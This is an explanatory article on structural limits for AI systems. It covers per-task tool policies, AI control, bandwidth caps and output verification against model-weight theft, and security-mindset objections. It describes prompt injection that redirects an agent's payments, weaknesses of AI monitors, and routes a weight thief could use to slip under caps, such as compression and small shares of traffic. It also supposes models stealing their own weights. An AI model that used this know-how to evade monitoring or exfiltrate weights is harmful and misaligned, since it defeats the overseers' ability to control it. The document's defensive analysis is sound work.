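# Imperfect structural limits on AI systems and the cost of getting round them undetected

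## What structural limits on AI are and what getting round them costs

A structural limit on an AI system is a restriction that hardware, software or procedure enforces from outside the AI model, and that works regardless of what the model understands or intends. Examples include a list of the tools a program may use, a spending cap, a computer with no internet connection, and a ceiling on how much data can leave a data centre in a day. Banks limit cashiers in much the same way. If a till never holds more than £500, a cashier can't steal more than that at once, so the manager has less need to know whether the cashier is honest.

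Most structural limits on AI have gaps, which are ways of doing what a limit is meant to prevent without being stopped by it. Using a gap is called circumvention, and it is undetected if the defender does not learn of it in time to act. People who work on security and AI safety disagree about what a limit with gaps is worth. Some think it is well worth having, provided that getting round it undetected takes a lot of resources. Others, reasoning from what they call the security mindset, reply that a capable optimiser (a system that searches for the actions that best achieve a goal) needs only one gap. The disagreement is older than the AI systems it now concerns, and a 1975 computing paper contains elements of both positions.

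### Judging an action and limiting it

An assistant that handles someone's mail and bills is an example of an agent, which is a large language model (an AI that reads and writes text) connected to tools, such as one that opens emails and one that sends money. The model proposes a step, an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is complete. A user might type "Pay my Acme invoice" when the inbox contains an email whose sender has planted an instruction telling the model to pay a different account. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and language models do not reliably resist it.

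One defence is to have a judge review each payment before it goes out. The judge might be the user, who approves or refuses it, or a second model that checks whether it looks harmful. Both are semantic checks, because the outcome depends on what the judge takes the action to mean. Semantic checks can catch a fraud that nobody wrote a rule against. But the planted text that misled the assistant may also mislead the second model, and people get tired. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 post about the company's programming agent, users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic takes it as a sign that review can become a habit.

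Structural limits on the same assistant would instead be a £500 ceiling on each card payment, a payment tool that accepts only payees on a list, and a computer that can reach only the mail server and the bank. The planted email cannot raise the card's ceiling, however persuasive it is. But these limits are crude, since the ceiling blocks an honest bill for £600 and lets through a fraudulent one for £499. They also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, an isolated space for the agent's tools, as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

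The same rule can sometimes take either form. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with an engineering team whose AI agents got stuck in a loop, asking each other for clarification for eleven days and running up a bill of $47,000. A budget would have stopped them, but it matters how the budget is enforced. In what Ye and Tan call soft enforcement, the model's instructions state the remaining budget, and models often overshoot it. In hard enforcement, a monitor outside the model adds up consumption after every action and halts the agent at the limit, whatever the agent does. Only hard enforcement is a structural limit, and an agent can still overshoot it because the monitor can count the tokens used (the word fragments in which models read and write) only after each call to the model ends. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000, or 40% too many, when the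 monitor halted it.

### A policy engine that uses both

A fixed list of permissions works well for a program with one job but poorly for a general assistant, because sending money is right when the user asks it to issue a refund and theft when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by writing a new policy for each task. Before the assistant starts, a separate language model reads only the user's request and the tool documentation, so that no planted email can reach it. It then writes out which sequences of tool calls the task allows. As the assistant works, ordinary code checks each call it proposes against the policy and refuses any that do not fit.

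For the Acme invoice, the policy requires the assistant to fetch the list of invoices before it pays anything. The payee must be Acme, and the amount must match an invoice on the list. If a hijacked assistant tries to pay a stranger, the code blocks every attempt. Someone who slipped a false Acme invoice onto the list could still get it paid, but the money would go to Acme.

Simple code can't check every requirement. If the user asks the assistant to summarise a file of notes and email the summary to Alice, such code can't tell whether the email is a faithful summary. The policy therefore adds a semantic check, in which a language model acts as a judge and gets the two texts and one yes-or-no question. Planted text in the notes might cause the judge to approve a bad summary. But a call goes through only if the code permits it *and* the judge approves, so the judge can't allow anything the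 code forbids. Even if the judge wrongly approves everything, the assistant can send only one email, only to Alice's address, and only after reading the notes.

Tiffany and colleagues tested the engine by supposing that an attacker controlled the assistant and that every AI judge always approved. They then asked whether any sequence of calls within the policy would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a collection of short office and banking tasks that they paired with 949 attacks, the policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks, depending on which of four models wrote the policies. Plain lists of permitted tools ruled out 83–87%. Toolathlon has longer tasks, and for these the researchers devised attacks that abuse the tools the task needs. In a sample run with all four models, the policies ruled out 62–85% of these attacks, and the lists ruled out 22–35%. The assistant completed nearly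 as many tasks with the policies as without them, but took longer.

These percentages come from a fixed list of attacks, so they don't measure how likely a determined attacker is to fail. An attacker who can choose a goal will choose one that the policy allows. More than four-fifths of the successful attacks on each benchmark depended on the meaning of content, usually content that the assistant produces. One attacker's goal was to change a candidate's rejection into a "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback, and rules about tools, order and recipients do little to prevent that. The results also depend on the assumptions that nothing can bypass the checking code, that the tools behave as documented, and that the model writing the policy is sound. The test could not count a gap caused by a programming error in the checker.

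### AI control

In the invoice example, the attacker is a stranger who sends emails. AI control aims to keep AI systems safe even if the systems themselves are trying to subvert the measures placed on them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, borrow the idea of the untrusted insider from computer security. They propose treating the model as a company treats an employee who might be a spy, with restricted access, logs and audits. They add that AI systems will probably do more specialised work than human staff, so the defender can restrict their permissions more narrowly. An untrusted model is one that the defender assumes might be working against them, though it may in fact be well behaved.

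Developers run a control evaluation to find out whether the measures would hold. A red team (people or models that attack a system to test it) trains or instructs the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for real harm, and the developers watch how far it gets. The measures tested usually combine judging the model's actions with limiting them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists both monitoring by other AI models and restrictions on what a system can do.

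The judging half has known weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes monitors as imperfect and vulnerable to adversarial attack. In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, researchers at the AI Security Institute expect control methods to stop working reliably beyond some level of capability, where the task becomes too hard for human auditors. This difficulty affects auditors but not a network boundary, which does not depend on understanding the model's work. If a boundary fails, it will be for other reasons, which the 1975 paper discusses.

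### The password and the padlock

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing secure computers. Some of them are structural limits, though the paper doesn't use that term. "Least privilege" gives every program and user the fewest permissions the job requires, and "fail-safe defaults" refuse access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Testers had tried to break into a large number of general-purpose systems and had succeeded every time.

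They then added two ideas from analysts of physical security, with the warning that both "apply only imperfectly to computer systems".

Work factor is the effort needed to defeat a protection, compared with the attacker's resources. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone who has to type every guess at a terminal would need about 26 days of nonstop typing to try them all if each guess takes five seconds, and half that on average to find the right one. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed that four letters might be adequate against this attacker. But a large computer that tries a million passwords a second would get through them all in under half a second. The defender can easily respond by adding letters. Each one multiplies the work by 26, so an eight-letter password would occupy the same computer for up to 58 hours.

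Compromise recording may not keep an attacker out, but it ensures that the owner learns of the break-in. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get the papers in a minute, but only by wrecking the cabinet, so the next person who comes for a file will see the damage. If the papers held a tactical plan, the army can then draw up a new one, making the stolen plan worthless.

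Both ideas apply less well to computers. The work needed to break a password is easy to estimate if guessing is the only attack considered, because anyone can count the guesses. Many other protections can't be broken by systematic trial, because no input opens them if they work as designed. The attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or search for an error in how programmers built the mechanism, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long either would take.

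Their reservation about recording is just as awkward. Breaking into a computer usually does no physical damage. Any traces left behind are themselves data, so a clever attacker can undo the changes and alter the record of the tampering.

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that most analysts and developers have since come to embrace both principles. Event logs have become an essential part of secure systems, and work factor drives the demand for longer passwords and encryption keys. However, Smith concedes that the work factors of different weaknesses often cannot be compared. Guessing a key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server are both searches by trial and error, but they take very different kinds of effort. This matters because an attacker needs only the attack that takes the least effort, and a defender who can estimate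 the effort exactly for one attack and not at all for another does not know which attack that is.

### Finding a gap, using it and being noticed

The cost of getting round a limit combines the effort of finding a gap, the effort of using it and the risk of being noticed. With the four-letter password, nearly all the effort goes into finding the right letters. Using them takes one login, and the owner may never know unless the system counts failed guesses. With the flimsy cabinet, anyone can see the gap and a crowbar is cheap, so the only deterrent is the near-certainty that somebody will notice. A programming error in a permission checker may take months to find but only a fraction of a second to use, and using it may leave no trace.

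A single limit can raise one of these costs without raising the others. Suppose an attacker has found a way to add an account to the bill-paying assistant's list of payees. The £500 ceiling didn't make that way harder to find, but it does make it tedious to use. Stealing £50,000 now takes a hundred payments, and each one adds a strange line to the user's bank statement. The ceiling does nothing to stop a thief who wants a single email from the inbox.

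## The case for limits that only raise the cost

People who defend limits with gaps build a general argument out of cases like the £500 ceiling, which slows a thief down without shutting the thief out:

1. The attacker's resources are finite. Any attacker, human or AI, can spend only so much time, money and computing power, and run only so many risks of discovery, before someone stops it.
2. The limit makes every route to the harm slow, conspicuous or both.
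3. The defender can respond to a slow or conspicuous attack before the harm is complete.
4. So a limit with gaps can still prevent the harm.

The second premise is the hardest to establish, because "every route" includes the ones the defender hasn't thought of. The third is sometimes unnecessary. If even the easiest route takes more resources than the attacker has, as with guessing a long enough password, the defender doesn't need to notice the attack. A theft can also be so slow that what is stolen has lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

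The argument works much better for cumulative harm than for harm that a single act completes, because cumulative harm requires many successful acts, and each one gives the defender another chance to notice.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, defends something close to the third premise in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), where he ranks detection above prevention. He recalls that his colleague Butler Lampson used to say that the alarm, not the lock, keeps burglars out of a house. Barak's example is someone who wants an AI model's help with a weapon of mass destruction. If the model's refusal is the only defence, that person has to get past it once, but if investigators follow up suspicious requests, the person has to escape notice with every request. Barak is writing about monitoring, which depends on a judge who may miss things. A structural limit can help the judge by forcing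 the attacker to act many times.

Cost can also deter attackers without any alarm. *SNAS* (2026) describes a system that gives internet access to programs running in sandboxes on Snowflake, a commercial data platform. Someone could rent many sandboxes and use them to attack other machines. The system limits each sandbox's connections and bandwidth, and every extra sandbox costs money. Some hostile traffic can still get out, but the attack is worse value than using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

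That reasoning fails when the attacker has no other target. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A thief who wants the weights of one particular model has to steal them from one of the few places that hold them, and will spend up to what the weights are worth. Security engineers have worked out the cost argument in most detail for this kind of theft, and their main tool is a cap on how much data can leave the building.

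None of them claims that such limits would hold against unlimited capability. Anthropic presented the cap it adopted in 2025 as part of a defence against non-state attackers. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for a much stronger opponent, equal to 1,000 experts working for years with state backing and up to $1 billion, but they aim only for security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation. Their first draft leaves out measures designed specifically for AI models that try to steal themselves, though they expect the defences against spies to provide much of the same protection.

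### Delay, detection and response

People who protect nuclear sites and bank vaults have long used barriers that they expect an intruder to get through. They ask how long each barrier will hold and when the alarm will go off.

Suppose an intruder needs one minute to climb a fence, one to cross the yard, three to force the door of a building and six to cut open the safe inside. The guards need eight minutes to arrive after an alarm, so they arrive before the safe is open only if more than eight of those eleven minutes remain when the alarm goes off. If a sensor on the fence goes off as the intruder lands in the yard, ten minutes of work remain and the guards arrive with two minutes to spare. If the only sensor is on the door and goes off as the door gives way, six minutes remain and the guards arrive two minutes after the safe is open.

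The delay remaining when an intruder is detected must exceed the guards' response time. Delay before detection doesn't help, so the owner of the site with the door sensor would gain nothing by doubling the height of the fence, whereas a safe that takes three minutes longer to cut would let the guards arrive with a minute to spare. A sensor is also no help if it detects the intruder too late for guards to respond in time. If the fence sensor misses one intruder in ten, the site fails one time in ten, even if the door sensor never misses anyone. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same thinking to buildings that hold AI models, and call for layers of security that make guards more likely to detect an intruder before the intruder reaches the protected rooms.

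In a data centre, the delay is the time it takes to copy the weights out, and the response may be as simple as cutting a connection. Two incidents at Anthropic give some idea of how long detection and response can take, though neither was a theft of weights. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the flaw had been open for several weeks. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office cited the company's own account of the second incident, which dated from the same month and went undetected for about three months before it was found in the records of Anthropic's model evaluations.

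A barrier that held for two days would have left ample time for a 90-minute response, but would have been useless if nobody noticed anything for three months. Sending terabytes through a metered outbound connection is harder to overlook than misusing a login, so a theft of weights might well be discovered sooner. A defender can count on that only if a person or an automated system is monitoring the traffic.

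### How long it takes to copy a model

A bandwidth cap is a simple mechanism. In the version that *SNAS* describes, a small program inside the operating system checks the size of each outgoing packet of data and calculates when the next one may leave. At a cap of one megabyte per second, the packet after a 1,500-byte packet must wait 1.5 milliseconds. The program never examines the packet's contents. Supporters of caps also like that the program is short enough to check line by line, so a programming error is less likely to go unnoticed.

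A cap on outbound data works because weights are large. Passwords, emails and source code are small enough to send over almost any connection, but the weights of a leading model take up a terabyte or more. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes a million seconds to send, or about 11.6 days. The cap applies however the thief got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

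A thief who used the whole cap would leave no room for the customers, who would soon complain. To stay unnoticed, the thief has to take a small share of the traffic. The time needed is then

time = size of the weights ÷ (cap × share of the traffic used).

If the thief can use only 1% of the traffic unnoticed, stealing a terabyte takes 1,157 days, or more than three years. A model a tenth that size takes about 116 days.

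| Size of weights | Whole cap of 1 MB/s | 10% of it | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 TB | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1 TB | 11.6 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 GB | 1.2 days | 11.6 days | 116 days |

The first column is more reliable than the other two. It follows from the size of the file and the cap on how fast data can leave, so it holds even if the thief controls every computer in the building, as long as the cap itself works. The other two columns also depend on how much traffic a thief can take before somebody notices, which is an assumption about the defender's monitoring that could be wrong.

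The delay a cap imposes depends on the size of the smallest copy still worth stealing. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that thieves who accept some extra work afterwards could shrink weights at least sixteenfold with little loss of quality, and estimated that this cuts the time needed from months to days. For the terabyte in the table, a sixteenfold reduction cuts 11.6 days to 17 hours and three years to about ten weeks. A developer who sets a cap by the size of the file on disk will therefore overestimate the delay.

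A daily cap can also make an error-prone filter good enough. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed that a language model check outgoing messages and flag any that do not read like ordinary text. Such a filter will mistakenly flag many honest messages that customers want, so Karvonen suggested letting flagged messages through up to a daily limit. He took the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 to be two terabytes. With a limit of 100 megabytes a day, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 20,000 days, or about 55 years, to steal them. At one gigabyte a day with no filtering, the theft would take 2,000 days. Karvonen noted that compression would shorten these times. The 55-year figure also depends on the filter flagging every message that contains weights, which is much less certain than the arithmetic.

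### Fitting the customers through the exit

A developer can't set the cap below what its customers need. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a 2026 post by Roy Rinberg and co-authors, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte in size. A cap high enough to let all that text out would also let the whole model out in a day. The cap of one megabyte per second in the table allows only 86 gigabytes a day, less than a tenth of what OpenAI would need by that estimate. A reader who commented on the post estimated that a data centre produces one to ten terabytes of text a day and that the weights are also one to ten terabytes, so getting the weights out under a cap that fits the text would take between two and a half hours and ten days.

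Another reader objected that people would surely notice if every customer request failed for 24 hours. That is true, and it makes the full-speed theft conspicuous. But a real cap has to leave room for busy hours, and a thief can use the spare capacity at quiet times without displacing any customer requests.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2024 to make weight theft harder by shrinking the legitimate traffic. He also suggested limiting the total amount of data that leaves the servers, which is stricter than limiting its speed. If everything the model ever sends to customers adds up to less than the size of its weights, the developer can set the total low enough that a thief never gets a complete copy, even with full control of the servers.

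Greenblatt worked through an extreme example to test whether this is possible for a popular model. Suppose a future model writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, and the developer can compress the text to a tenth of a bit per token. The 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens then come to 8 × 10¹³ bits, or 10 terabytes. Greenblatt guessed that the model's weights would be 100 terabytes, ten times as much.

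The compression relies on a weaker model whose theft would not matter much. Copies of it on both sides of the exit predict what the strong model will write next, so the strong model's server needs to send only the corrections. In small experiments, this method brought the text below one bit per token, and Greenblatt doubted that it would get below a tenth of a bit without further measures. This difference matters because at one bit per token the 8 billion books take up 100 terabytes, which leaves no margin.

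Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that the scheme could, relatively cheaply, ensure that nobody could take the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance that serious effort to compress text and restrict uploads would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. He said he was no security expert and thought the answer depended on figures known only inside the AI companies. Supporters of limits that make evasion harder without ruling it out are likewise far more confident that a cap would help than that it would be enough.

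*Text compression can help secure model weights*, a later paper, reports that ordinary compression software reduces text to about a third of its size, and that methods using a language model's predictions reduce it to about a tenth. In its experiments on real chatbot conversations, a general model compressed the text to 18% of its size, and versions tuned to particular subjects compressed it to 9%. Assuming roughly a terabyte of text a day and a terabyte of weights, compression to 9% would let the developer tighten the cap until a theft took about eleven days instead of one.

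Rinberg and his co-authors also tried a method that sends out almost no data. A small model outside the protected area attempts the user's problem, then sends ten yes-or-no questions about it to the large model inside. The small model uses the answers, which total ten bits, to revise its attempt. This closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. When the method works, the traffic shrinks to between 0.4% and 0.06% of its former size, which would stretch the one day to somewhere between eight months and four and a half years. The method fails too often for a commercial service, but it shows that under a tight cap users get only part of the large model's ability.

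### From a proposal to a hardware standard

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the computers that hold its model weights, as one of more than 100 security measures. The controls limit how fast data can leave, and security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone may be copying weights. The company expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even an attacker who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. To set the limits, its engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why, which the company said also improved their ability to detect and respond to other problems.

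Anthropic's stated aim matches the rule from physical security that the delay should be long enough for detection and response. The announcement gives no figure for the cap, the size of the models or the time to detection, so an outsider can't calculate whether the delay is long enough.

The SL5 standard relies more heavily on the cap. SL5 is short for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defined in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of the standard in March 2026. The draft would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit outgoing data to a rate low enough to make stealing the weights infeasible within any time that matters. The draft also calls for monitoring,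 but the cap is meant to prevent theft even if the monitoring fails and nobody notices the attempt.

If that works, the argument no longer needs its third premise. The defender doesn't have to respond, because the model will be out of date before the thief has a full copy. This requires very little legitimate traffic, so the standard is mainly meant for developers whose models do AI research inside the company and provide most of their value there, not through millions of users. When traffic must cross the boundary, the draft suggests that developers strip out the model's intermediate reasoning, combine results before sending them, or send only a plan for a weaker model to carry out.

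These limits also hinder legitimate work. Training a model across several sites involves moving large amounts of data between them, and under the draft any transfer above the cap would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may prove infeasible, and they have not yet set a figure for the cap. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at leading developers falls short of SL5, and that these developers will probably not reach it before AI systems can automate AI research.

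### Checking the traffic under the cap

A public service can't shrink its traffic that far, so it needs a way to reduce the share that a thief can use unnoticed. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) measured one such method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They assume that an attacker fully controls the server running the model and tries to send the weights out in replies to users. The defence is to check whether the model would really have written those replies.

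Language models choose each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. Running the same model again with the same prompt and seed should produce nearly the same text, apart from small differences caused by how the hardware rounds its sums. The operator therefore records every prompt, reply and seed. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of these records and computes which tokens the model could plausibly have produced. Tampered replies contain tokens outside that set. Checking a finished reply takes much less computing than writing one, because the server can examine all its tokens at once.

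Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four openly available models with 500 prompts. With the checks in place on the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, an attacker could send less than 0.5% of the information they could have sent otherwise. If a data centre sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, the attacker could take at most 5 gigabytes of that, so copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The true rate is probably lower, because the bound includes every token the checker would accept, even if an attacker could not use it. However, a determined attacker might find prompts that let more information through than the 500 tested.

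The 200 days apply only to a thief who wants to stay unnoticed. One who doesn't care can ignore the checks and send the whole terabyte at full speed in a day, unless somebody cuts the connection. Rinberg and colleagues therefore sort thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before any human can intervene. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives a security team time to act. A slow one takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having. In a comment on his 2026 post, Rinberg says the cap is meant to turn fast thefts into intermediate ones, and monitoring is meant to turn intermediate thefts into slow ones.

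The measurement also holds only if the checking server is honest and the attacker can neither reach the records nor predict which replies the server will check. Rinberg and colleagues further assume that nothing leaves the server except through the inspected channel. They do not offer the method as a defence on its own.

### Large weights, small traffic and no other way out

The size of the weights is partly outside the defender's control. Greenblatt later wrote that his proposal looked somewhat less compelling because developers, OpenAI in particular, had started to favour smaller models that do more computing for each answer. He guessed, with very little confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, which would put it near the bottom row of the table. He thought this did only limited damage to his case, since much of what such models write is intermediate reasoning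 that never has to leave the building. The largest models have stayed large, though. The reader who estimated one to ten terabytes cited Elon Musk's figures for his company xAI's Grok models, which were 3 trillion parameters for Grok-3 and Grok-4 and 6 trillion for Grok-5.

Some valuable models are small by design. A company may train a private add-on for a public model, and such an add-on typically takes up 10 to 200 megabytes. Rinberg and his co-authors estimate that a team of about 20 people sends out roughly 0.7 gigabytes a day in ordinary use of AI tools. If outgoing data were capped at that level, an add-on could still be copied out within eight hours, and the smallest in about twenty minutes.

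Legitimate traffic may also grow faster than the weights. All the compression results above are for text, and Karvonen expected images and audio to be harder. Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume that the models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they are not, the developer needs some other control.

The arithmetic also covers only what passes through the metered exit. Someone can carry a storage device out of the building, and if a standard has large transfers made by encrypted device, that creates a second route to guard. The developer may also not own the machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them, and expresses doubt that Anthropic could withstand a corporate espionage team at one of those companies. An Anthropic employee replied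 that, as far as they knew, the company was highly protected against the groups it had promised to withstand, including partners' staff with physical access to the machines. Greenblatt accepted that his scheme would leave physical theft possible, but thought that forcing thieves to resort to it would be a big win in itself.

An intruder may not need the weights. The model's ordinary answers can help a rival train an imitation, which is why the SL5 draft lists outputs among the things to protect. Someone who has broken into the data centre can also run the model there for their own purposes, while sending out no more than a few pages of text. Greenblatt judged this considerably less bad than losing the weights, though still a source of huge problems, and guessed that a developer could make it hard for the intruder to continue for long undetected.

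## The security-mindset objection that one gap is enough

The case for limits that make undetected circumvention harder but not impossible depends on claims about every route to the harm, including routes nobody has thought of. Critics doubt that a defender can know enough to make such claims. A capable optimiser will search for routes the defender missed, and finding one is enough if a single act completes the harm.

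Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument at length in 2017 in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue. Coral, who works in computer security, tries to explain to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is much harder to write than software that merely works.

### Rare inputs and directed search

Coral asks Amber to imagine a program that takes in one kilobyte of data each time someone uses it. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them, or one in 10²³⁰⁰, make the program do something its designer never intended. If users sent in a billion random inputs a second, they would need about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit one of these. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old, so random testing would never reveal the problem.

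Someone who understands the program can study how the code handles data, work out what would confuse it and build that input, rather than choosing inputs at random. Coral stresses that the danger comes more from the search than from any hostility behind it. Any process that selects strongly for some outcome can push a program into states its designer didn't imagine. An AI agent with a job to finish might find a way round its budget simply because that way scores best.

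The example shows that a gap can be extremely rare and still easy to find, but not that every rare gap is. A correct password is also one input among a vast number, and if it is long and random, cleverness doesn't help in guessing it, because a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one. A bug is different because the code around it contains clues. The effort needed to find a gap depends on what the searcher can learn along the way, so nobody can work it out by counting inputs.

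### Seven keys on one disk

Yudkowsky divides security thinking into two skills. The easier one, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder one is finding an assumption that a safety argument depends on and redesigning the system so that the argument no longer needs it.

His example is a file of users' passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that an intruder will read the file, so they encrypt it and hide the decryption key somewhere else on the disk. A programmer with the security mindset would rather not store the passwords at all, so the computer keeps only a one-way hash of each, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An intruder who reads the file finds nothing that the login page will accept.

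Amber thinks that hiding a key is nearly as good, since the intruder now has to steal two things. Coral asks whether seven keys in seven places would be practically unbreakable. The chances of finding each key aren't independent. An intruder who has already read the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and the other six keys are on the same disk. If there is a 1% chance that such a way exists, the risk of losing all seven keys is about 1%. That is a hundred thousand times higher than the one in ten million it would be if the intruder had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each key. An eighth key wouldn't reduce the risk and might even raise it, because each hiding place needs special code, which could contain a bug that exposes the disk.

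It is easy to make the same mistake with structural limits by counting a spending cap, a list of permitted tools and a network filter as three separate obstacles when they all run on one operating system. A single flaw in that system could remove all three. Limits of different kinds are less likely to fail together. A flaw in an operating system doesn't open a locked door, which is one reason people who protect model weights also care about guards and buildings.

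### A wall that should not depend on the attacker being slow

Coral wants a primary defence that is "supposed to just work and be unassailable", and distrusts a series of weaker ones. In her example, an amateur invents twenty codes and applies them one after another, confident that they can't all be breakable, and an intern at the US National Security Agency cracks the result in an afternoon.

Yudkowsky then steps out of the dialogue to apply this to AI. He had once been discussing how to watch for sudden progress in an AI system left to improve itself unattended overnight. The other person thought it unlikely that a system would gain power so fast, but Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess. The system should measure its own improvement and, past a threshold, suspend itself until a programmer has checked it. He would also let a system use only methods an operator has approved,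 so that safety never depends on someone pressing a stop button in time.

This conflicts with the rule from physical security that the delay an intruder still faces must exceed the guards' response time. Following that rule requires estimating how fast the intruder can work, and Yudkowsky doesn't want safety to depend on such an estimate if any other design is available. He objects to limits that hold only while the attacker is slow, but his own proposals, a threshold that halts the system and a list of approved methods, become structural limits when something outside the AI model enforces them.

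He goes further and says that no AI system should ever run a search that would hurt people if it succeeded. In his view, a system that would harm its makers if it had unlimited power is already trying to harm them and only lacks the means. He thinks the developers should build something else instead of closing off the system's options one at a time.

Applied strictly, the rule would forbid much of AI control, which starts from an untrusted model that may be running such a search. Developers can't reliably tell which models are running one, so a company that followed the rule would have to stop using every model it couldn't clear. If a company keeps using them anyway, it may be making the mistake Yudkowsky warns of, but it has even more reason to limit what those models can do.

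### Paddy, Brian and a million bugs

Yudkowsky's argument includes no figures for how much work an attack takes, but Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave some in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He supposed that a large program such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that each one turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing.

Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get the list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job, so he can test its software for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian's job is to find the bugs before Paddy does. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and control of the commercial laboratories that evaluate software, and he gets 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

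With a million bugs to find, a tester finds one every 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. Anderson wrote that Brian finds 100,000, which gives him a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. But Anderson's own figures imply that Brian's 10,000,000 hours yield only 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total.

| | Hours of testing a year | Bugs found in a year | Chance of having found a particular bug |
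|---|---|---|---|
| Paddy | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| Brian, as printed | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Brian, recomputed | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

The slip makes Anderson's case look weaker than it is. Brian does ten thousand times as much work as Paddy and is still 99% likely to have missed the one bug that matters. After ten years of testing the same program, Paddy has found about ten bugs, and Brian has roughly a 10% chance of having found any particular one of them. The chance that Brian has found all ten is less than one in a billion. Even at the higher rate that Anderson printed, it would be only about 1%.

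Paddy wins because he can use any bug, while Brian has to find the same one. Brian would need about 690 million hours, or 69 years at his present rate, for an even chance of finding it. The size of Brian's disadvantage depends on the number of bugs, so Anderson looked for ways to reduce how many of them matter.

If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100,000 hours to find a useful one, and has to recruit a hundred volunteers or trade discoveries with other subversives. Anderson thought this made little difference, since 100,000 hours is still a hundredth of what Brian does in a year. One repair might also remove many bugs at once. If half of the dangerous ones were stack overflows, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for, a new compiler might eliminate them all, which in the model would double Paddy's work.

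Anderson's most promising suggestion was to make the part of the system that security depends on so small that testers can find its bugs. If that part contained only ten bugs, each as rare as before, Paddy would need 100 million hours to find one, which is 100,000 years at his rate. Anderson didn't expect anyone to sell such a system soon, because a small trusted core makes applications harder to write, and operating system companies need to attract developers.

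A structural limit can be that small. The program behind a bandwidth cap has to count bytes and delay packets, but it doesn't have to run users' applications. However, everything the limit relies on counts toward its size, and unnecessary code accumulates even in careful projects. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a study in which Anthropic used its model Claude to examine 25 large projects. Eleven of them were meant for users who log in, and in all eleven, people who hadn't logged in could reach some code that should have been closed to them. One was OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, which let strangers reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. The fix put about a fifth of the code beyond their reach. Anthropic pointed out that removing access to code reduces the risk from all the unknown bugs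 in it, including any that attackers already use.

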